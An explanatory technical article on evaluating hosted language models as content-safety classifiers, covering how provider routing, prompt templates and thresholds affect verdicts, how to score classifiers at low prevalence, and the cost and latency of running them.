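# Hosted language models as content-safety classifiers: comparing them, reproducing their verdicts and showing which model judged an item

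## What a hosted safety classifier is and what its verdict depends on

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and labels it as following or breaking a content policy, sometimes naming the part of the policy that the text breaks. Social platforms use these classifiers to check comments and messages, and AI developers use them to screen what users type to a chatbot and what it replies. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm made in partnership with Nvidia, calls them guardrail models. A classifier's verdict is the final label it gives an item, which can be safe, unsafe or a category of harm.

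Many organisations classify text by sending it over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the machines of another company, the provider. The provider may also be the developer, the organisation that trained the model, or the developer may have published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone can host a copy. One model name can then refer to several installations, and the customer sees only the name and the answer. This matters when a platform has to explain months later why it removed a post, or when a researcher wants colleagues to get the same labels.

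### Four kinds of classifier

The kinds differ mainly in who writes the policy and how it reaches the model.

A moderation endpoint judges content against categories that the provider fixed in advance, so the caller sends no policy. OpenAI's omni-moderation, a current example, covers thirteen categories according to OpenAI's guide, including harassment, hate, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. For each item it returns an overall yes or no (`flagged`), plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a model based on GPT-4o, with scores calibrated to reflect how likely the text is to match the category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that classifiers of this type are not given a written policy. Instead, people label thousands of examples under a policy,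 and the model infers the boundary from those examples.

Open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also come with built-in categories, but their developers publish the weights. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) with nine harm categories. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the models have an unusual third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. To build that label, the team trained stricter and looser models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, used them to judge data they had not been trained on, and marked the items on which the models disagreed as controversial. One variant of Qwen3Guard writes out its judgment of a whole prompt or response, while another scores a response token by token (a token is a word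 or part of one) as the chatbot produces it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The caller supplies a written policy with every request, and the model reasons from it to a verdict. A games forum, for example, can write a rule about posts on cheating and later change it without training a model. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes the model hard to run on all of a platform's content.

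General-purpose models can also classify content when prompted to. Artificial Analysis tried this with the ordinary gpt-oss models, using its own short instruction to return the label in JSON, a machine-readable text format, and it presents the results as exploratory. Some providers can also restrict the reply to a fixed schema, so that the model fills in set fields rather than writing free text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, but for sentiment and topic labels rather than safety.

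These categories overlap. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists Google's ShieldGemma among models with ready-made definitions of harm, but Artificial Analysis wrote its own guideline for ShieldGemma and grouped it with the models that take a policy at run time.

### From comment to verdict

Suppose a visitor to a football forum writes, "Somebody should break his legs before Saturday." The forum checks comments with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it reaches through a router. A router is a service that passes each request for a named model to one of several providers.

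The forum's software first combines the policy and the comment into a request, with the policy in the system message, where standing instructions belong, and the comment in the user message. OpenAI recommends that the policy contain an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples, and reports that 400 to 600 tokens seemed the best length in early testing. Serving software then converts the two messages into a single text in a format called harmony before the model receives them. OpenAI warns in its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, that the models will not work correctly in any other format.

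That conversion can add words that the forum didn't write. If the forum sets no reasoning effort, the default of "medium" applies. The official template for the base gpt-oss model, which Carrigan helped revise in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, also writes the current date into the prompt. A host that served gpt-oss-safeguard with the same template would send the model a slightly different prompt each day for identical requests, though the date is probably irrelevant to a comment about broken legs.

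Closed models have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's interface and got the right answer, even after supplying his own system prompt. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, users complain that such hidden text interferes with their tests and has grown more intrusive, though they provide no measurements. A client library can also add text. According to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company's any-guardrail library appends a short output instruction so that the reply ends in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Two callers with the same policy therefore send different prompts if only one of them uses the library.

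The request now reaches the router. One copy of OpenRouter's page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists two providers for the model, Amazon Bedrock and Groq, with automatic failover between them. Another copy lists only Groq. An endpoint is the model as one provider offers it, with that provider's settings, so the same model name referred to two endpoints in the first case and one in the second, even though the forum's code could have been the same both times. By default, OpenRouter chooses among endpoints based on recent outages and price, so it can send the comment to one provider after a brief fault at the other.

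The chosen provider runs the model on its serving stack, which consists of its hardware, software and numerical settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider could do to a model while keeping its name. It could quantize the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. It could also fine-tune it, add a watermark or a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the defaults for how the model picks its next word, or route requests internally to a related variant. The list doesn't record what the providers in the paper's sample actually did.

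Sometimes the provider announces that the model will change. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a page of its programming reference, lists both `omni-moderation-latest` and `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`. The dated name identifies a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model. The name ending in "latest" is an alias, which a provider may point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's guide says the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint.

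The model returns its answer as text or data, which the forum's own code has to turn into a verdict. Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, publishes a short worked example for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The policy specifies JSON output with a field called `violation`, and the code blocks the request if that field equals the number 1 and prints "Allowed" otherwise. If the model returned the 1 as text, in quotation marks, the comparison would fail and the code would allow a comment that the model had judged a violation. A stray sentence before the JSON would stop the program with an error, so the forum has to decide beforehand whether to publish or hold the comment when that happens. The output of guard models also needs parsing. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic-language models, uses pattern matching to extract the label, harm category and refusal label from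 Qwen3Guard's output.

An error can also look like a valid response. Li and colleagues saw providers return an empty body or an error message with a success status code. When a caller asks OpenAI for moderation scores alongside a generated reply, the response can contain an error in place of the scores. A caller who treats every response that reports no violation as safe will approve comments that never received a verdict.

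Finally, the verdict can depend on a threshold. The forum may not need one with gpt-oss-safeguard, which returns a label, but with omni-moderation it might remove anything that scores above 0.60 for violence. If the comment scores 0.62 this month and 0.58 after an upgrade, the verdict changes even though the forum changed nothing. This is why OpenAI warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. More generally, Valdes Gonzalez writes that the confidence signals hosted models return are not directly comparable across versions or providers. If the forum uses the ready-made `flagged` field instead, OpenAI sets the thresholds. A contributor to the developer-forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* claims that those thresholds are unpublished and are not 0.50, but this is an outsider's inference.

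### The service as a tuple

Since so much can vary behind a name, Li and colleagues propose to treat the hosted service, rather than the model, as the thing one measures. They define it as a tuple, an ordered list of attributes:

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

- $v$ is the model variant or checkpoint label (a checkpoint is one exact set of weights).
- $p$ is the provider.
- $\pi$ is the protocol, the form of request and response that the endpoint supports.
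- $W$ is the context limit, the amount of text that the endpoint will in practice accept.
- $C$ is the price schedule.
- $L$ is the distribution of latency and throughput, that is, of waiting times and output speeds.
- $R$ is reliability, including how well a caller can recover from errors.
- $t$ is the time of measurement.

If any entry differs, it is a different service. Price does not alter the model's answer, but a router that weighs price will send the comment elsewhere when prices change. The context limit matters for long policies because an endpoint with a smaller limit may cut the text short or refuse it.

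The definition comes from the team behind AI Ping, a service that measures and routes between providers. The team declares this as a possible conflict of interest. Their data cover general open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in the last quarter of 2025, with no safety classifiers singled out, but the definition does not depend on the task. The team also separates claims about a model's identity into three levels of strength. A claim can cover a family of related models, a variant (one named release) or a checkpoint (the exact released weights). A provider's model name does not establish which checkpoint the provider is serving.

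For a safety verdict the tuple leaves out the caller's side. Let $q$ be the policy, $x$ the comment, $M_S(q,x)$ the answer that service $S$ returns, and $h_\tau$ the caller's parser with its threshold $\tau$. The verdict is then

$$y = h_\tau\big(M_S(q, x)\big).$$

The caller controls $q$ and $h_\tau$ and can keep a copy of $x$, but only partly controls $S$. A moderation endpoint takes no $q$. Its policy is built into $v$, so an upgrade can change it.

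### Scoring verdicts against labels

An evaluator judges a classifier by comparing its verdicts with labels that the evaluator accepts as correct, usually human ones. When "unsafe" is the positive result, true positives ($TP$) are unsafe items the classifier flagged, and false negatives ($FN$) are unsafe items it missed. False positives ($FP$) are safe items it flagged, and true negatives ($TN$) are safe items it let through.

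$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of unsafe content that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of safe content that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged content that is unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

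A classifier's F1 score depends partly on what share of the test set is unsafe. Suppose 70 of 1,000 comments are unsafe, about the proportion of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a public test set of real chatbot traffic. A classifier that catches 56 of the 70 and wrongly flags 46 of the 930 safe comments has 80% recall and 95% specificity. Its precision is only 55%, meaning nearly half of the comments it flags are safe, and its F1 is 0.65. With the same recall and specificity on a test set that is half unsafe, its F1 would be about 0.86.

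The caller also chooses how to turn a model's labels into a safe or unsafe verdict. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which counts as unsafe in what the Qwen Team calls strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports that switching the 8-billion-parameter model from strict to loose mode, with the same weights, raised F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 and lowered it on another dataset, Aegis, from 91.4 to 76.0.

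None of these measures shows whether individual verdicts stay the same from one run to the next. Suppose the classifier judges the 1,000 comments twice, and on the second run misses a different 14 unsafe comments and wrongly flags a different 46 safe ones. Every score stays the same, but the verdicts on 28 unsafe and 92 safe comments have changed. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs, providers or versions, is therefore 12%.

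### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Say the football forum removed the comment on 3 March, and its author appeals in June.

The verdict is repeatable if the forum sends the same policy and comment to the same endpoint again and gets "unsafe" again. It is reproducible if another party also gets "unsafe", for instance an outside appeals body that uses its own account or runs the published weights on its own machines. Reproducing a verdict is easier when people can keep a copy of the model. Valdes Gonzalez, discussing text classification in general, points out that an organisation running its own small trained model can store the weights, configuration and logs and roll back to an earlier version, whereas a hosted model's behaviour can change when the provider updates it.

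The March verdict is traceable if the forum's log records the model and version that judged the comment, the provider, the policy text, the threshold and the time. A written rationale, which gpt-oss-safeguard can supply, helps the comment's author understand the removal but does not identify the model that wrote it.

A log entry can be complete but still false. The forum knows only what the router and the provider reported. If the provider had swapped in a quantized copy of the model under the same name, the forum would have recorded that name without knowing about the change. The verdict is verifiable if someone can check that the record is true.

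A verdict can have one of these properties without the others. Even if the forum's log records everything correctly, the June retest might return "safe" because the provider has since changed a setting or because the comment was already near the boundary. The original verdict would then be traceable but not repeatable. The endpoint might also return "unsafe" every time in a hundred runs while the log records only that word and an alias, which would make the verdict repeatable but leave the snapshot that produced it unknown. A matching verdict from the appeals body would support the removal, but it would be weak evidence that the same model had judged the comment in March, since many classifiers would flag a call to break someone's legs.

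## Measuring detection quality

A platform choosing a classifier needs to know how often the classifier will misjudge the platform's content under the platform's rules. Public benchmarks can't quite measure this, because other people chose both the texts and the rules. *GuardSet-X* (2025), itself a benchmark, argues that many earlier ones rest on ad hoc lists of risks and that the same risk category can mean different things in different domains. For instance, a question about lethal doses means something different on a forum for pharmacists than on a forum for teenagers.

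### Building a fair comparison

The most useful test set is a sample of the platform's own traffic, labelled under its own policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built one for Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two of the researchers independently labelled each post as safe or unsafe and by type of harm, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.813.

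In one study's random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, only 2.7% were unsafe (an appendix gives 2.4%). That leaves about two dozen unsafe posts for estimating recall. If a model catches 16 of 24, its measured recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 82%. An evaluator needs about 140 unsafe posts to estimate a recall near 90% to within five percentage points either way, and finding that many on Bluesky means labelling about 5,000 random posts.

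Evaluators can save labelling effort by adding items that are likely to be unsafe, but if they add only items the current system has flagged, they won't find the ones it misses. Majumdar and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that were closest in meaning to posts it had labelled. They judged 34.6% of these unsafe. They also collected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated and a final 1,000 from verified organisations, to test for false alarms. Evaluators have to analyse the random posts separately, since only those posts show how common unsafe content is.

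Even careful reviewers can disagree about the right label. Majumdar and colleagues took posts that two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labeled differently, and two of the researchers independently picked the better decision. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27). Where one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two researchers agreed in 40% of cases. A classifier that differs from the reference label on such a post is not clearly wrong, so it helps to mark disputed items and score them separately.

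Every classifier that accepts a written policy should get the same policy text. Moderation endpoints can't take one, and guard models normally run on their built-in categories, so the evaluator has to decide before the test which of those categories count as violations. One of Nvidia's guard models has a profanity category, for example, which a forum that allows swearing should not count as "unsafe". The prompt around the policy should follow each developer's documentation, even if the prompts then look quite different. In the prompts that Artificial Analysis published, WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, gets fixed questions about a user's request and the chatbot's reply, while IBM's Granite Guardian gets a criterion inside a tagged block and answers yes or no.

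Scores from separate tests can rarely be compared directly. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library treats two scores as comparable only if they share a dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software, according to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page. The library also shows a missing score as a blank, not zero.

### Refused and malformed answers

Some requests end without a usable verdict, and refusals tend to be more common for the worst content. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models past moderation decisions as examples, Google's interface refused 11.4% of the already moderated posts they sent to Gemini 3.5, while GPT-5.6 refused none. A filter blocked the refused prompts before Gemini produced anything, most often for posts with sexual content or nudity. The researchers suspect that explicit material among the examples contributed.

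A model's measured recall depends on how the evaluator counts refusals, which many evaluations never state. Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe posts, of which a model flags 80, misses 9 and refuses to classify 11. If the evaluator drops the refusals, recall is 80/89, or about 90%. If refusals count as "unsafe", recall is 91%, and if they count as "safe", it is 80%.

The sensible rule is to score an unusable answer as the platform would treat it in production, after the same number of retries, and to report how many answers were unusable. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* wrapper treats any answer it can't parse as a violation and marks it as a parse failure. This protects recall but lowers specificity, because a malformed answer about a harmless post becomes a false positive.

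Artificial Analysis says it converts each model's native answer to safe or unsafe, but gives no rule for answers that cannot be converted. It also capped answer length, so a reasoning model could hit the cap before reaching a verdict, leaving nothing to score.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis tested every classifier on the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The test covered only users' prompts, not chatbots' replies. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next token, except for omni-moderation, which has no temperature setting. Nvidia partnered on the project and makes several of the models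 tested, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

The headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so ToxicChat doesn't count for more because of its size. F1 still depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest.

The policies differed too. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis wrote a policy with definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples. ShieldGemma got a short guideline, and Granite Guardian got a criterion that included jailbreak attempts, which the gpt-oss-safeguard policy did not list. The ordinary gpt-oss models received no list of harms. Any gap between gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard in this test therefore reflects the prompts as well as the models.

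Artificial Analysis presents the scores in interactive charts and declines to name a single best guardrail. The larger limitation for anyone buying a hosted service is that it ran every model except omni-moderation on its own servers. Those results describe the published weights in one careful set-up and do not test what a provider returns under the same model name.

A classifier's measured false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of safe prompts. In Mozilla.ai's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 44% of those in OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

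### Hate speech under four definitions

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) includes hosted models in its evaluation, HateDecide, though its main subject is structured decision models. These take a question, a set of allowed answers and optional criteria, and return one answer with a score for each option. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, is a hosted service with an undisclosed architecture. The researchers recorded its version, 1.13.0, and ran the other decision models on their own machine. For comparison, they used two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and several other classifiers, including CoPE, which its developers trained to apply a supplied policy.

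The four English datasets define hate differently. Dynamic has 4,120 test texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers. Its definition of hate excludes attacks on people solely for being men, white or heterosexual. MHS has 3,203 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain has 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab. HateCheck has 3,728 constructed cases that test particular abilities, such as telling a threat from a quotation that condemns one.

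Since the share of hateful texts runs from 24% in MHS to 69% in HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each class:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{hate}} + F_1^{\text{non-hate}}\right)$$

A classifier that labeled every MHS comment non-hateful would score 0.431 on this measure. The following results are from prompts that included each dataset's definition.

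| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | .826 | .691 | .738 | .960 |
| Decider (2 billion parameters) | .586 | .801 | .677 | .730 |
| CoPE | .826 | .676 | .641 | .936 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .858 | .691 | .677 | .974 |
| GPT-6 Sol | .897 | .682 | .776 | .976 |

Jev comes within 1.6 points of Sol on HateCheck and costs about 97% less. But HateCheck's cases are artificial, and the researchers want the result confirmed on everyday traffic. On MHS, which consists of real comments, the small Decider model beats both commercial models by at least 11 points. It trails them badly on Dynamic and HateCheck, however, so a model's rank on one of these datasets is a poor guide to its rank on another.

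Paschalides and colleagues compared models on identical texts to check which differences were more than chance. They resampled each test set 10,000 times, keeping near-duplicates together, and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a difference as significant only if the resulting interval, widened to account for the number of comparisons, excluded zero. The commercial models significantly outperformed all the decision models only on Dynamic.

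In the same study, supplying a written definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 of 28 pairings of model and dataset, worsened it in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. Among the decision models, it changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions. One model built on Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer on 21% of the Dynamic texts, going from wrong to right on 7% and from right to wrong on 14%. A smaller version changed nearly one answer in five, but its macro-F1 moved by less than a point.

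Splitting the definition into separate questions (does the text target a group, and is it abusive?) helped no more reliably. On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, it significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The declines came mostly from rules that required every answer to be yes. On HateCheck, Decider's recall for hate fell from 0.76 to 0.17.

Majumdar and colleagues got a more encouraging result on Bluesky, where adding detailed policy rules to bare label descriptions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. This is possibly because they labelled posts specifically for Bluesky's policy. Paschalides and colleagues had to take their definitions from the documentation of older datasets or, for HateXplain, from earlier work. A model can apply such a definition correctly and still contradict the dataset's label. The studies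 also used different models, so this explanation remains untested. It does support labelling one's own sample under the exact policy the classifier will receive, as Paschalides and colleagues recommend for platforms without their own annotations.

### Llama Guard under Bluesky's policy

Guard models with built-in categories may not adapt when a caller supplies different ones. On the random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 with its own list of harms and 0.24 with Bluesky's complete policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model they used as a baseline, reached 0.44 with the same Bluesky policy.

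Llama Guard with its own category list flagged 11.5% of random posts, over four times the share that human annotators judged unsafe, but caught only 42% of the unsafe ones. Using the Bluesky policy instead reduced false alarms and raised recall to 50%. Many of the remaining misses fell in categories the policy defines. Llama Guard often passed graphic media, as well as targeted insults and profanity that belonged under "rude". It also marked several cases of nudity as safe because it classified them as non-explicit.

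Training a guard model to accept new policies does not necessarily solve the problem. Shieldstral, a safety model made for that purpose, caught 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose Mistral model.

These figures come from about two dozen unsafe posts, and some posts included images, so the exact scores may not apply to a text-only forum. But the larger sets of moderated and near-moderated posts support the same conclusion about Llama Guard. On the moderated posts, with Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard's recall was 0.61, compared with 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout.

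### When a trained classifier does better

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes an internal test in which a model judges each text under several policies at once and is scored correct only if every label is right. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and the 20-billion version 43.6%. The much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% in its reasoning mode, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal policy-reading model, scored 52.2%. Low scores are expected on such a test, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 59% of the time.

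The differences are smaller on public data. On ToxicChat, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 79.3%, the smaller version 79.9%, and Safety Reasoner 81.3%. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. Mozilla.ai, which runs its own tests on that dataset, measured 82.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard and, on its *Nemotron Content Safety* page, 82.4% for Nvidia's model.

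OpenAI's report repeats the company's concession that trained classifiers can do better, and suggests that a dedicated one may be worth the effort for more complex risks, but it gives no scores for such a classifier. HateDecide provides a rough check on the claim, although it did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. It trained DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, on between 15,000 and 28,000 labelled texts from one dataset at a time. On held-out texts from the same dataset, DistilBERT scored between .80 and .82, well above both commercial models on MHS and somewhat above them on HateXplain. On Dynamic it scored .803, below Jev's .826.

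The advantage disappeared when the content changed. After training on MHS, DistilBERT scored .429 on Dynamic and .273 on HateCheck. So a trained classifier suits a platform with plenty of labeled examples and fairly stable rules. By contrast, OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when the domain is nuanced, developers lack enough samples for each risk, and explainable labels matter more than speed.

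### How rare unsafe content changes precision

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which covers 14 models and 79,331 samples, treats recall as the critical measure because it considers a miss worse than a false alarm. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard model had the highest recall, at 84%, ahead of larger models. But recall doesn't measure how many flagged posts are harmless, which depends heavily on how rare unsafe content is.

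If a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 checks 10,000 items, 7% of which are unsafe, it correctly flags 630 of the 700 unsafe items and wrongly flags 465 of the 9,300 safe ones. The table shows the same calculation for Bluesky's rate and for a platform where one item in 200 is unsafe.

| Share unsafe | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 630 | 465 | 58% |
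| 2.7% | 243 | 487 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

In general, with $r$ for recall, $s$ for specificity and $\pi$ for the unsafe share,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

If 0.5% of posts were unsafe, moderators would look through 543 flagged posts to find 45 violations. If the platform removed flagged posts automatically, it would delete about eleven harmless posts for every harmful one. To reach even 50% precision with the same recall, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.55%. XSTest can't measure specificity that precisely, because it has only 250 safe prompts and a single false flag lowers the result by 0.4 percentage points.

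The Bluesky data show the effect. With the platform's policy, Llama Guard's precision was 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and 0.16 on random posts, which contained far more safe material for it to flag wrongly. Recall fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.50.

### Setting a threshold

A classifier that returns a score lets the platform trade off misses against false flags by choosing a threshold. The evaluator runs the classifier on part of the labelled sample and calculates recall and specificity at each possible threshold. If the sample has a larger share of unsafe items than real traffic, the formula above converts these results to the precision the platform would see in that traffic. The evaluator then checks the chosen threshold on the rest of the sample, because results on the items used to choose it will overstate its performance.

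Where to set it depends on what each kind of error costs. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring specificity for social platforms and consumer chat, and recall for clinical tools and child safety. If a score $p$ really is the probability that an item is unsafe, the choice has a simple form. Let $c_{FN}$ be the cost of missing an unsafe item and $c_{FP}$ the cost of flagging a safe one. Flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and letting the item through costs $p\,c_{FN}$, so flagging is cheaper when

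$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

A platform that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false flag would then flag everything above 0.10.

Scores are seldom probabilities in this sense on a new platform, even when the developer calibrated them. Suppose a developer calibrated a score on a set that was half unsafe, so that 60% of items scoring 0.60 were unsafe. If 7% of a platform's traffic is unsafe, and its safe and unsafe items otherwise resemble those in the developer's set, about 10% of items scoring 0.60 would be unsafe. If 0.5% of the traffic is unsafe, the figure would be below 1%.

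A library's default threshold can't take account of this. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* wrapper rejects an item when any category score exceeds 0.5, even if OpenAI didn't flag it. Two customers of the same endpoint could therefore reach different verdicts on the same item if one uses the wrapper and the other uses OpenAI's own flag.

For similar reasons, different models can't share a threshold, because a score of 0.6 can mean something different for each. Omni-moderation returns a score for each category. One interface in HateDecide reads the probabilities that an unmodified language model assigns to the allowed answers. Artificial Analysis asked the ordinary gpt-oss models to write a score into their JSON, and that score need not correspond to any probability inside the model. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard returns no score. The categories also differ between models. White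 Circle's *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark for moderation models, maps its single category for violence to three Llama Guard categories.

An evaluator can compare models by setting each one's threshold so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of safe posts, say 2%, and then comparing their recall. A classifier that returns only labels has no threshold to adjust, so the evaluator measures its false-flag rate and sets the other models' thresholds to match it.

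A platform can also use confidence scores to choose which items get a second opinion. In an exploratory analysis, Paschalides and colleagues classified texts with Laya, a small and fast decision model, and sent those with the lowest confidence scores to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 improved on all three datasets they tried. A platform that does this has to choose the confidence cut-off using a sample of its own content, because Laya's scores may behave differently on other content.

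## Measuring cost and latency

A classifier that detects harmful content well can still be too expensive or too slow to run on every comment. Cost and latency both depend heavily on how much text the model reads and writes, so a price per token or a developer's claim about speed isn't enough to estimate them.

### The cost of a verdict

Most hosted language models charge by the token, with one price for input and a higher one for output. The average cost of one item is

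$$C = a\,(n_{in}\,p_{in} + n_{out}\,p_{out}) + f h.$$

Here $n_{in}$ is the number of input tokens (the policy, the comment and anything the template adds), and $n_{out}$ is the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning. The prices per input and output token are $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$. The average number of calls per item is $a$, which rises above 1 when the caller retries failed calls. In the last term, $f$ is the share of items that the classifier wrongly flags, and $h$ is the cost of having a person review one.

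OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page still lists the model's mid-2026 price of $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. An item with 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens therefore costs $0.000075 plus $0.000045, or $120 per million items. If the model reasons for longer and writes 400 tokens, a million items cost $195. The forum can't tell from the policy or the comment how long the output will be, so it has to measure output length on a sample of its own comments.

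Retries add little to the bill when they are rare. If 2% of calls fail and the forum retries each once, the cost rises by $2.40 per million items.

Human review can cost far more than the model. Take a classifier with 95% specificity on traffic that is 7% unsafe, which wrongly flags 46,500 of every million items. If a moderator earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing those false flags costs $7,750, about 65 times the model's fee of $120. Raising specificity by one percentage point would save $1,550. A model that charged ten times as much could then be the cheaper choice, provided it gained that point without losing recall. (Moderators also have to review the correct flags, but that cost is the same for any two classifiers with equal recall.)

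### Caching a long policy

The forum sends the same policy with every comment. A provider that has just processed a prompt can keep the intermediate results and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text, and many providers charge less for the reused part. OpenRouter lists a cached price of $0.0375 per million tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, half the normal input price. If $n_c$ of the input tokens come from the cache at price $p_c$, the input cost becomes

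$$(n_{in}-n_c)\,p_{in} + n_c\,p_c.$$

Caching therefore saves $37.50 per million items for every 1,000 tokens of policy. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard has roughly 300 words, or perhaps 450 tokens, so caching it would save only about $17. With a 5,000-token policy, a 200-token comment and 150 tokens of output, caching cuts the cost of a million items from $435 to $247.50.

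Those are best cases, because some calls will miss the cache. OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.0512 per million input tokens for this model. If caching explains the whole discount, about 63% of their input tokens came from the cache. Callers can raise their share of cached tokens by putting the policy first, keeping it identical in every call, and placing usernames, timestamps and the comment after it.

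### How long a verdict takes

Li and colleagues separate two measures of speed. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. Throughput is the number of output tokens per second after that. Together they give the end-to-end time, approximately:

$$T \approx T_{first} + \frac{n_{out}}{\text{tokens per second}}.$$

Longer inputs, queues at the provider and network delay all increase the time to the first token, while reasoning increases the time spent generating tokens. OpenRouter reports 460 tokens per second for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. At that speed, 150 tokens take 0.33 seconds and 400 take 0.87. If the first token arrived after 0.2 seconds, the forum would wait about half a second for the 150-token answer and just over a second for the 400-token one.

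Time to first token matters less for a classifier than for a chatbot, whose user reads the reply as it appears. A forum can't act on a partial verdict, and a reasoning model's first tokens are usually part of its reasoning.

A median also doesn't show how long the slowest requests, known as the tail, take. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the time within which 95% of requests finish. Suppose the forum checks 20 comments in parallel before it displays a page. If slow requests occur independently, readers will wait longer than the p95 on 64% of pages, because at least one of the 20 checks will exceed it ($1-0.95^{20}$).

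Li and colleagues recommend publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of latency, partly because their own rates of slow responses depend on a threshold they have not released. In their late-2025 data on general open-weight models, listed prices differed less between providers than latency and throughput did, so two endpoints with the same price can differ a good deal in speed.

### Checking inputs and outputs

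Artificial Analysis points out that a check on the user's prompt can run before or alongside the request to the main model, but a check on the chatbot's reply may force the operator to hold the reply until the check finishes.

Suppose a chatbot begins its reply after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 4 seconds. An input check that starts when the chatbot does and takes 0.34 seconds adds no delay, because it finishes before the first words are ready. A check that takes 1.4 seconds delays those words by 0.9 seconds.

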